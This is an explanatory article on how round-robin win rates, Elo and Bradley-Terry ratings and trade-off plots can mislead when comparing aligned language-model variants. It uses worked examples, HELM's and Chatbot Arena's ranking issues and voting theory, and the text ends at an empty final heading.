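# How round-robin win rates can mislead when comparing aligned model variants

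## What is a round-robin win rate, and how does it become a point on a trade-off plot?

A round-robin win rate is a language model's average win rate against each of the other models in a pool. To measure it, a judge compares answers from every pair of models, as every player faces every other in a round-robin tournament.

Researchers often use such scores to compare the results of alignment training, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that behaves as its developers want. They usually make several variants of one base model. One variant might learn by imitating good answers and another by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. Checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved during a training run, also count as variants. The developers want to know whether a new method has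 made the model more helpful, and whether it has also made the model less safe.

### Judging answers in pairs

These questions have no answer key. A request for advice about a difficult landlord has many acceptable replies, and a judge who scores one reply out of ten must first decide what a seven means. It is easier to say which of two replies is better. AI judges also seem to do better with comparisons. *MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of model responses in 47 languages, found that AI judges scored responses substantially more reliably when they saw two side by side than when they saw one alone, even if the judge scoring single responses had three graded examples to learn from.

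Round-robins do not always have this advantage. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested AI judges on picking the best of four answers, and a full round-robin of pairwise verdicts did worse than scoring each answer separately. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the round-robin reached 12.3% on the paper's measure of successful picking, against 26.2% for separate scores, and used more than twice as much text.

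The judge may be a person. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with two models at once. At each turn, the worker picked one of the two responses, which counted as a win for the model that wrote it, and the conversation continued from there. People often disagree on such choices. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

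The judge is increasingly another language model, which receives the prompt, the two answers and an instruction about what to look for. How closely it agrees with people depends on the quality being judged. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checked an AI judge against native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on roughly 100 samples per language. When neither side called a tie, the AI judge and the speakers picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. Safety in a clinical setting is harder to judge. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of six clinicians. Excluding ties, GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on safety 71.6% of the time, while a single clinician matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time.

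The order of the answers also affects AI judges' verdicts. The judge in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) chose whichever text came first in 58.1% of cases. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising inside model responses, ran eight AI judges twice, swapping the two answers the second time. On average, 31.4% of the verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders, and even the most consistent judge had an error rate of 24.4%.

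The usual remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders. Evaluators handle conflicting verdicts in different ways. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) awards a win only if both orders favour the same model and otherwise records a tie. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* follows the same rule, and 22.8% of its matches end as ties, although the judge itself almost never returns a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the judge's degree of preference over both orders. Beikzadeh and colleagues had GPT-5 play 50 patients, showed half of them one order and half the other, and took a majority vote.

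The common convention, which the rest of this discussion follows, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Bai and colleagues instead discarded comparisons where a worker was unsure. If a model wins on 40 prompts, loses on 20 and ties on 40, its win rate is 60% when ties count as half a win and 67% when they are excluded.

### From a table of pairs to one number

The head-to-head win rate of model i against model j, written p(i,j), is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers i's answer, with a tie counting as half. The two win rates for a pair add up to one, so p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j). The head-to-head matrix is a square table of all these numbers. In the invented example below, which has three variants, each row shows how one variant fares against the others.

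| | against A | against B | against C | round-robin win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% |
| C | 25% | 30% | – | 27.5% |

The last column is the average of each row. For a pool of n models, the round-robin win rate of model i is

w(i) = [sum of p(i,j) over every other model j] / (n − 1).

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, interpret almost the same quantity as the chance that an item beats an opponent drawn at random from the pool. (Their average also includes the item itself, at 50%, which pulls every score slightly towards 50% without changing the order.) A's 67.5% is therefore its chance of beating a random opponent from this particular pool, not its chance against B or C specifically. Because every win for one model is a loss for another, the round-robin win rates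 in any pool average exactly 50%.

A design that needs fewer comparisons tests every model against one fixed baseline b and reports p(i,b), a single column of the matrix. The AlpacaEval benchmark does this with GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. If C were the baseline in the table above, A would score 75% and B 70%, without any direct comparison between A and B.

Comparing each model with a single baseline can take far fewer comparisons than a round-robin. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ran both designs on 22 models and 750 prompts. One baseline took 16,500 comparisons per judge, and all possible pairs took 173,250. Xu and colleagues still recommend the round-robin because they found that rankings against a single baseline changed with the choice of baseline.

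### Bradley-Terry strengths and Elo ratings

Many evaluators summarise the matrix with a fitted rating rather than a plain average. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each competitor i has one strength number s(i) and that only the difference between two strengths determines the odds between them:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))).

Equal strengths give 50%. An Elo rating, familiar from chess, is the same strength on a stretched scale. One unit of s is about 174 Elo points, and the formula becomes

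p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400)),

where R is the rating. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,200 therefore means nothing without the rating of another model in the same fit. Evaluators often set one model's rating to zero, or make the ratings average zero, for convenience.

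Bai and colleagues obtained their ratings by maximum likelihood, that is, by searching for the ratings under which the observed choices would have been most probable. For a pair in which workers chose model A on N(A) occasions and model B on N(B), the log-likelihood is

−N(A) · ln(1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))) − N(B) · ln(1 + e^(s(A) − s(B))),

with s equal to the Elo rating divided by about 174. Adding these terms over all the pairs and maximising the total gives the fitted ratings.

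With only two models, the fit reproduces the data, so 64 wins out of 100 become a lead of 100 points. With more models, the fit has to compromise among the win rates. Seven models have 21 head-to-head win rates, but seven ratings have only six independent differences to fit them with. In the invented table, if the ratings match A's 60% against B and B's 70% against C, the Bradley-Terry model gives A 77.8% against C. The table has 75%, so no set of three ratings fits it exactly.

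Bai and colleagues warned that Elo scores "may not actually be transitive" because they reduce pairwise comparisons to a single scale. Their example uses scores from a preference model, which supplies the rewards in RLHF. These scores are on the same scale as s. If a leads b by 2 and b leads c by 2, each lead corresponds to a win rate of 88%. Adding the leads puts a ahead of c by 4, which corresponds to a win rate of 98%, but Bai and colleagues would expect the true rate to be lower.

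### From two sets of comparisons to a plot

A single rating cannot show a trade-off, so the evaluator runs the procedure once for each quality. Bai and colleagues collected their data in two versions of the same task. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the models for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The two versions therefore differ in both the prompts and the question put to the judge. In the published ratings, a higher score is better for both qualities.

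Each variant now has two scores, one from each set of comparisons, which serve as its coordinates on a trade-off plot. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) drew such a plot in *Constitutional AI*, with Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness on the axes. Round-robin win rates work equally well as coordinates, and Beikzadeh and colleagues used them for empathy and safety. They compared seven models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, GPT-4o, and five variants they trained from Mistral. All seven answered 600 test questions from people seeking mental-health support, and GPT-5 judged every pair of models on each quality. The results for the five trained variants follow, where DPO stands for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

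| Variant | Empathy | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merger of an empathy and a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitation of empathetic answers | 20.9% | 44.8% |

A Pareto improvement, a term from economics, is a change that makes a model better on at least one axis and worse on none. Going by the coordinates, multi-objective DPO is a Pareto improvement on the merged model because it scores higher on both axes. It is not a Pareto improvement on DPO on empathy alone, because it scores 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety. Which of those two models a developer should prefer depends on how much each quality matters, which the plot does not show.

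The Pareto frontier consists of the models on which no other model in the pool is a Pareto improvement. Here it has three members: DPO on empathy alone, multi-objective DPO and joint-loss DPO. Joint-loss DPO is on the frontier by a margin of only 0.1 percentage points in safety, and Beikzadeh and colleagues found no significant difference in safety when they tested the two multi-objective variants directly against each other. A model's place on the frontier can therefore depend on a very small difference. *LLMAdBench*, which plots users' overall preference against their likelihood of clicking on an advertisement, describes its marked points as Pareto-efficient "under the point estimates", meaning without allowance for sampling error.

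### Cycles, and the condition that excludes them

This procedure reduces a table of pairwise results to one number per model on each axis. Whether that number preserves the information in the table depends on how consistent the pairwise results are with one another.

Pairwise preferences can be intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all greater than ½. A sensible judge can produce such a cycle by comparing answers on accuracy, brevity and tone and picking whichever is better on two of the three. Suppose variant A ranks first in accuracy, second in brevity and third in tone. B ranks second in accuracy, third in brevity and first in tone. C ranks third in accuracy, first in brevity and second in tone. A then beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on brevity and tone. If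 each of these wins happens on 60% of prompts, all three variants have a round-robin win rate of 50%, even though every pair has a clear winner.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition that excludes cycles and asks for something more. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) writes it, for any three models i, j and k, as

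if p(i,j) ≥ ½ and p(j,k) ≥ ½, then p(i,k) ≥ max{p(i,j), p(j,k)}.

The three variants in the first table meet the condition. A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so A must beat C at least 70% of the time, and it does so 75% of the time. If A beat C only 65% of the time, the condition would fail, even though A would still beat both other variants and there would be no cycle.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, describe strong stochastic transitivity in another way, as the existence of an order in which the higher of any two items does at least as well as the lower one against every other opponent. If A is above B in this order, A's average cannot be lower than B's. Shah and Wainwright therefore note that, under this condition, ranking by average score agrees with the underlying order.

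Every set of win rates that obeys the Bradley-Terry model also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the reverse does not hold. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort declines in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it is ahead by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise lean towards the more comfortable one. Car 2 then beats car 4 every time, while car 1 beats car 3 only seven times in eight. If each car had a single strength score that determined its win rates, car 3's lead over car 4 would have to be larger than car 1's lead over car 2. But car 3 beats car 4 five times in eight, while car 1 beats car 2 six times in eight, so no single scale can reproduce the win rates even though the order of the cars is clear.

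Judging language models plausibly involves weighing several considerations at once, as choosing a car does. Shah and colleagues cite experiments on human choice in which one-number models fitted badly but strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Whether it also holds for variants of a language model, whose answers may differ in small and mixed ways, has to be tested, and the result affects how to read a trade-off plot. If a new variant is above and to the right of the old one, its two averages, or two fitted ratings, are higher, but it may not be better on both counts.

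## Why can two models swap places when only their opponents change?

A round-robin win rate averages over every opponent in the pool, so the gap between two models reflects more than the contest between them. For any two models A and B in a pool of n, subtracting one average from the other and replacing p(B,A) with 1 − p(A,B) gives

w(A) − w(B) = [2p(A,B) − 1 + sum of (p(A,j) − p(B,j)) over every other opponent j] / (n − 1).

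The first part, 2p(A,B) − 1, is A's margin over B when a judge compares the two directly. If A wins 55% to 45%, the margin is 10 percentage points. Every other term measures how much better A does than B against a third model j. A pool of seven has five of these terms, and each can be as large as the direct margin. If B does better than A against enough of the other models, B gets the higher average win rate even though A beats B directly.

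### An example with a consistent judge

Suppose a judge compares three variants on 100 prompts and, on each prompt, ranks their answers in a consistent order.

| Number of prompts | Order of the answers, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | A and C equal, then B |
| 30 | B, then A and C equal |
| 35 | A, B, C |
| 15 | B, C, A |

A beats B on 20 + 35 = 55 prompts. B beats C on 30 + 35 + 15 = 80. A and C tie on 50 prompts and A wins 35 of the other 50, so counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate against C is 60%.

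| | against A | against B | against C | round-robin win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| C | 40% | 20% | – | 30% |

A beats both B and C, yet B has the highest round-robin win rate. In the formula, A gains 10 points from its direct margin over B but loses 20 because it does that much worse than B against C. Dividing the total of −10 by two opponents leaves A 5 points behind B. Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the three win rates would also put B first. If the evaluator drops C from the pool, A leads B by 55% to 45%, although the answers from A and B and the judge's verdicts on them are unchanged.

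Ties cause much of this problem, so variants of one model are especially prone to it. Suppose A and C are checkpoints from the same training run, while B comes from a different method and never ties with C. A and C are likely to give many answers that a judge cannot separate, and every tie pulls their head-to-head win rate towards 50%. If they tie on half the prompts, neither can score above 75% against the other, even by winning all the rest. B can score up to 100% against C.

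Against C, A won 35 of the 50 prompts on which the judge had a preference. If the evaluator discarded ties instead of splitting them, A's score against C would rise from 60% to 70%, and A would be level with B at 62.5% instead of behind it.

A near-copy is a model whose answers hardly differ from those of another model in the pool. C is related to A in this example but is not a near-copy of it. It matches A on half the prompts and does much worse on 35 others, where B's answer is better than C's but worse than A's. A near-copy of A would have the opposite effect to C. A would score about 50% against it and B about 45%, which would add 5 points to A's side of the sum. A near-copy of B would also add 5 points, because A would beat it 55% of the time while B scored 50%. Any three near-copies of A or B would put A back in front.

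### When the order is safe, and when near-copies can reverse it

Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such reversals. It requires that whenever p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both at least ½, p(i,k) is at least as large as the larger of the two. If a set of win rates satisfies this condition and A beats B, then A's win rate against any third model j is at least as high as B's.

- If B beats j or draws level with it, the condition applies to A, B and j in that order, and p(A,j) is at least p(B,j).
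- If B loses to j and A does not, p(A,j) is at least ½ and p(B,j) is below ½.
- If both lose to j, the condition applies to j, A and B in that order. So j does at least as well against B as against A, which again means that p(A,j) is at least p(B,j).

So no term in the sum is negative and the direct margin is positive, which gives A the higher round-robin win rate in every pool that includes both models. This holds for the Bradley-Terry model and for every other model in which the win rate rises with the difference between two merit scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* calls this family linear stochastic transitivity.

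Weaker conditions do not rule out a reversal. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, lists two, which both apply when i beats j and j beats k. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that i also beats k. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires i to beat k by at least the smaller of the other two margins. The running example satisfies both, since A's 60% against C is above 50% and above A's 55% against B. It fails only the strong condition, which would require A to win at least 80% against C. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) also uses a three-item example to show that the weak condition does not guarantee that the better of two items does at least as well against every third. An evaluator who finds no cycles in the pairwise results has therefore not ruled out a reversal.

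When the strong condition fails, some pool will reverse a pair, because one model beats another but does worse against a third. Failure means that i beats j and j beats k, but p(i,k) is smaller than p(j,k) or p(i,j). If it is smaller than p(j,k), then i beats j but does worse than j against k. If it is smaller than p(i,j), then j beats k but does worse than k against i.

Call these three models A, B and C. Each near-copy of C adds the same negative amount, p(A,C) − p(B,C), to the sum in the gap formula. Enough of them will outweigh A's direct margin and anything that the other opponents contribute. In a pool that has only A, B and m models equivalent to C, B overtakes A when

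m > (2p(A,B) − 1) / (p(B,C) − p(A,C)).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.10 / 0.20, or one half, so one copy of C is enough to put B ahead. Further copies widen B's lead.

| Models equivalent to C in the pool | A | B | A's lead in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | +10.0 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 62.5% | −5.0 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 68.3% | −10.0 |
| 5 | 59.2% | 74.2% | −15.0 |
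| 10 | 59.5% | 76.8% | −17.3 |

As more copies of C are added, A's average win rate approaches 60% and B's approaches 80%, which are their win rates against C alone. The round-robin becomes a test against a single baseline, and A's win over B has almost no effect on the result.

A milder failure requires more copies. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 65% of the time. In a pool of just these three, A's average win rate is 62.5% and B's is 55%. If the pool has four models equivalent to C, counting C itself, A and B tie, and a fifth puts B ahead. A developer can cause this unintentionally by entering many checkpoints saved late in one training run, because they are near-copies of each other.

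### Gaps change even when the order does not

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, so that no pool of opponents can reverse the order, and that A leads B by 100 Elo points. Against an opponent midway between them, A scores 57.1% and B 42.9%, a difference of about 14 percentage points. Against an opponent 400 Elo points below B, A scores 94.7% and B 90.9%, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Both models beat the weaker opponent almost every time, so their win rates can't differ much.

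These differences affect the average win rates. In direct comparison, A wins 64% to 36%, a margin of 28 percentage points. With ten added opponents midway between A and B, the gap in round-robin win rate is 15.5 percentage points. If those ten opponents are instead rated 400 points below B, the gap is 6.0 percentage points.

On a trade-off plot drawn from such averages, the distance between two models therefore depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding weak baselines, such as the base model before any alignment training, pushes the strong variants closer together. The models in a pool can also be close in helpfulness but far apart in harmlessness. A gain of 6 points on one axis may then represent as large a lead in strength as a gain of 15 on the other, so readers who weigh gains against losses by eye may misjudge the trade-off. Readers also can't compare a win rate of 70% in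 one paper with 65% in another if the papers used different pools.

### Swaps in the HELM benchmark

A published ranking shows a reversal at the top. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a suite of tests from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its win rates compare benchmark scores, not judged answers. In the version discussed here, each model received a score on each of 16 core scenarios and beat every model that scored lower on that scenario. HELM ranked models by their mean win rate, which averages these wins over opponents and scenarios.

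Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two of 37 models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included Cohere Medium, a weaker model from the same family as Cohere XXL. Their explanation is that a model slightly worse than its larger relative at everything loses to that relative on every scenario but loses to unrelated rivals on only some.

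In the paper's example, one model scores 10 on each of three tasks and another scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second model wins two tasks out of three. Adding a third model that scores 9 on every task gives both an average win rate of 66.7%, because the first model beats it on all three tasks and the second on only two. Adding a fourth model with the same scores as the third puts the first model ahead, by 77.8% to 66.7%.

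Perlitz and colleagues consider this the expected case, because developers commonly release several sizes of a model with similar strengths. They also note that someone could deliberately push a model to the top by entering many models that are almost equal to it but get one sentence wrong in each scenario.

The weaker relative helps its family in this mechanism but hurts it in the running example, because the two procedures treat small deficits differently. When scores are compared, even a tiny deficit counts as a full loss, so a model can win nearly every comparison with a slightly worse relative. A judge who sees two almost identical answers may call a tie or choose more or less at random, so the model gets closer to half a win per comparison. With judged answers, a model therefore gains many wins from a relative only if the relative is visibly worse on most prompts.

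Closely matched models also swapped places in HELM. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled the scenarios, pairs at the top of the ranking changed order about 22% of the time, even though the pool of models stayed the same.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found similar reversals in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers ranked models on each subject by their average rank in accuracy, speed and brevity. For high-school world history, they started with 15 models and added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, and GPT-3.5 rose from fifth to fourth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Small changes probably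 alter the order more easily when only three rankings are averaged than they would over hundreds of prompts.

In March 2025, CRFM switched from mean win rate to mean score to rank models on its new general leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Stanford CRFM (2025) explained that the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and that small variations in scenario scores can invert ranks. Later leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also report mean scores.

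A mean score does not change when another model joins the comparison, but it has other drawbacks. The scores must share a scale, so CRFM had to convert one scenario's marks from a range of 1 to 10 to a range of 0 to 1. A single scenario can also greatly affect a model's rank. Gemini 2.0 Flash took first place in the initial HELM Capabilities results mainly because of its high score on a mathematics test, while other models led on the remaining four scenarios. Evaluators who have only pairwise verdicts cannot follow HELM's example, because they have no separate scores to average.

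### Borda's rule and Condorcet's rule

If each prompt is treated as a voter who ranks the models, averaging wins over a whole pool is an established voting rule, the Borda count of 1781. It gives a model one point for every model below it on each ballot, and half a point for a tie. In the running example, A gets 115 points, B 125 and C 60. Dividing by the 200 points a model could have won gives the round-robin win rates of 57.5%, 62.5% and 30%. Condorcet's rule, from 1785, instead chooses the model that beats each of the others in a direct contest, which here is A.

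The case for Borda is that it counts how far apart two models are on each ballot. On the 55 prompts where A beats B, A is on average 1.2 places higher, with a tie counting as half a place. On the 45 prompts where B beats A, B is on average 1.7 places higher. If distance in the ranking is a rough measure of how much better an answer is, B's 45 wins together outweigh A's 55.

The weakness of this argument is that C alone creates the extra distance. Replacing C with ten near-copies would increase the distances much further, even though A's and B's outputs would stay the same.

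Borda here breaks a principle that the economist Kenneth Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how each voter compares those two. In 1950 he proved that, with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule can satisfy this principle and also produce a coherent ranking from any possible set of ballots, respect unanimous preferences and avoid letting one voter decide everything.

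Borda violates independence, while deciding each pair by majority satisfies it but may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. In the same MMLU data, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

Borda has another advantage, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) calls population consistency. If a model comes first on two separate sets of tasks, it also comes first when the evaluator merges them. No deterministic rule can guarantee this and also always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. But unlike some other rules, Borda fails the paper's test of clone consistency, which requires that adding near-duplicates leave the ranking unchanged.

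Their example is an imaginary pentathlon with three competitors. C beats both A and B in most events, and A beats only B, yet A and C tie for first under the Borda count. Anyone who thinks that beating every rival should settle the matter will regard this as a mistake, but someone who cares about placings across all five events may not.

Borda (mean win rate) also holds up well against developers who train on a benchmark's tasks, because broad performance is harder to fake than a few very high scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to bring a given model to the top. On a leaderboard of 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks, the median model needed 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the mean score and 12 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57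 subjects, the figures were 44.5, 16 and 29, in the same order.

The calculation assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score on that task and doesn't lower scores on others. It also held the set of rival models fixed, so it didn't test the cheat that Perlitz and colleagues described, which is to enter many slightly worse copies of one's own model.

The average win rate and Condorcet's rule agree when strong stochastic transitivity holds. When it fails, the choice between them depends on the question. The average win rate suits a developer who wants a model that does well against a whole field, provided that the pool resembles that field. A pool of rival assistants that customers are considering could resemble it, but a pool of whatever checkpoints were available probably does not. Condorcet's rule suits a choice between specific models, where a narrow win still counts and the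 size of a victory over a third model is irrelevant. A developer who claims that a new training method improves on the old one is comparing two models, so the direct contest between them is most relevant to that claim.

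## Does fitting Bradley-Terry or Elo ratings remove the dependence on the pool?

Fitted ratings depend on the pool unless the Bradley-Terry model describes the win rates correctly. If it does, a lead of 100 Elo points stays at about 100 points whichever opponents the evaluator adds, even though the gap in round-robin win rate changes. In a full round-robin, the ratings rank the models in the same order as their average win rates, whether or not Bradley-Terry is correct.

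### What the fit has to match

Suppose a judge compares models i and j on N(i,j) prompts, and i's head-to-head win rate is p(i,j). Write q(i,j) for the win rate that the ratings predict, which is 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))). The log-likelihood is

sum over all pairs of N(i,j) · [p(i,j) · ln q(i,j) + p(j,i) · ln q(j,i)].

The best ratings are those at which a small change in any one strength no longer raises this total. If s(i) rises slightly, ln q(i,j) rises at the rate 1 − q(i,j) and ln q(j,i) falls at the rate q(i,j). The bracket therefore changes at the rate

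p(i,j) · [1 − q(i,j)] − [1 − p(i,j)] · q(i,j) = p(i,j) − q(i,j).

Adding up model i's pairs and setting the result to zero gives the stationary condition:

sum over j of N(i,j) · p(i,j) = sum over j of N(i,j) · q(i,j).

The left side is model i's number of wins, and the right side is the number its rating predicts. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so ratings that meet this condition for every model are the best fit.

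The condition restricts only each model's total wins, so a rating can predict too many wins against one opponent and too few against another, as long as the errors cancel. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues derive the condition for Elo ratings in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) and point out that many different tables of win rates produce identical ratings.

### Why the order stays the same

In a round-robin with the same number of prompts for every pair, N(i,j) cancels from both sides. The left side becomes the sum of model i's head-to-head win rates, which is (n − 1) · w(i) for a pool of n models. Adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary match of the model against itself, gives

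(n − 1) · w(i) + ½ = F(s(i)), where F(x) = sum over every model j of 1 / (1 + e^−(x − s(j))).

The function F is the same for every model and always increases with x, so a model with a higher round-robin win rate must have a higher rating. The fit changes the spacing between models but not their order.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves this result and extends it to schedules in which some models appear more often than others but opponents meet at random. The ratings then rank models by an average win rate that gives more weight to frequent opponents, so sampling one opponent ten times as often has the same effect on the order as entering ten copies of it.

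Data from real comparisons fit this pattern. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ranked models by Bradley-Terry ratings and by win rate on two sets of human judgements. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in the first set, where 11 models each had 501 to 529 comparisons, and 0.91 in the second, where 57 models each had 954 to 30,416.

Fitting the running example's three win rates with equal weight puts B 24.5 Elo points above A and C 135 points below A.

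| | Observed win rate | Win rate predicted by the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 55% | 46.5% |
| A against C | 60% | 68.5% |
| B against C | 80% | 71.5% |

A's two observed win rates add up to 115, as do its two predicted rates, and the totals for B and C also match. But every individual prediction is off by 8.5 percentage points, and the ratings predict that B beats A 53.5% of the time when A actually wins 55%.

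Near-copies also change the fitted ratings. With only A and B in the pool, A leads by 35 points. Adding ten models equivalent to C puts B ahead by 130 points, a predicted win rate of 68% over A. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that many copies of an agent can inflate the Elo rating of another agent that beats it.

### When some pairs meet more often than others

Evaluators usually adopt ratings because their schedules are uneven. If one model meets only opponents 200 Elo points weaker and an equally strong model meets only opponents 200 points stronger, the first wins 76% of its comparisons and the second 24%. A plain average would rank them far apart. A Bradley-Terry fit will give them equal ratings, given enough data, if the Bradley-Terry model holds and other comparisons link the two groups of opponents.

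When the rating model is wrong, the number of comparisons per pair can determine the order. Suppose the evaluator in the running example collects 200 comparisons of A with B but only 100 of each other pair. A wins 110 times against B and 60 times against C. B wins 90 times against A and 80 times against C. Both have 170 wins from 300 comparisons, so the fit gives them equal ratings. More comparisons of A with B, at the same win rate, would put A ahead.

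| Comparisons of A with B for each comparison of the other pairs | A's fitted lead over B in Elo points |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −170.4 |
| 1 | −24.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | +15.7 |
| 10 | +26.7 |

The underlying win rates are the same in every row. Larger samples would not change the results, because each row already assumes that the evaluator knows the win rates exactly. In the first row, A and B never meet, so their order depends entirely on how each does against C.

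Tang and colleagues constructed a more extreme case from win rates that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so a full round-robin would rank the five players correctly. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and do at least as well as player 3 against every other opponent. Both would beat player 5 in 99% of games, but in this schedule only player 3 meets player 5. The schedule links player 2 to player 5 only through player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%. Adding the log-odds along that chain makes player 2 look only slightly stronger than player 5. The fitted ratings therefore predict that player 3 beats player 2 about 98% of the time.

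The confidence intervals did not reveal the error. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games from this schedule and resampled them, the interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2's strength and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3's. Such intervals measure how much the ratings would vary with new data from the same schedule, not how far they would move under a different schedule.

### Uneven sampling on a public leaderboard

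Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard uses Bradley-Terry ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers' models appeared far more often than others' in data collected between January and March 2025. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped sampling 205 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries.

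To test whether removing models affects rankings, *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models on two types of task. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons came from one type and most of the next 1,000 from the other. Model B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first type but only 20% on the second. When D was removed halfway through, A and D ranked lower and B and C ranked higher than when all four stayed. D's rating was then based mostly on the first type of task, while the other models were also rated on the later comparisons.

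A second simulation gave seven models true Bradley-Terry strengths and restricted which pairs could be compared. A sparse schedule misordered four of the seven, while a denser one with the same total of 2,000 comparisons recovered the correct order. Since the results were generated from a Bradley-Terry model, the errors came from too little information linking the models, not from a wrong model. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of models, the data cannot determine the ratings of one group relative to the other.

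Arena disputed several of the paper's other claims but confirmed that it samples the best models more often, to improve the experience for users. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. Since July 2025, the fit has given less weight to more frequent comparisons, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, this keeps the scores "unbiased" however the site sets its sampling probabilities.

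Whether that is right depends on what the scores are supposed to estimate. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the platform, defines a model's true score as its score in the best Bradley-Terry fit when every pair is equally likely to be compared, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. It divides each vote's weight by the probability of sampling that pair. With enough votes on every pair, this removes the effect of uneven sampling, but the resulting order is the one an equal round-robin would give. In the running example with twice as many comparisons of A and B, halving the weight of those comparisons turns the tie into a 24.5-point lead for B, although A still beats B head to head.

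Reweighting also cannot supply comparisons that never happened, such as those between a new model and one removed from the site before the new one was added. The pool is also larger than the list readers see, since Arena noted in August 2025 that comparisons with models missing from the leaderboard still affect the scores of those on it.

### A test for whether ratings can fit

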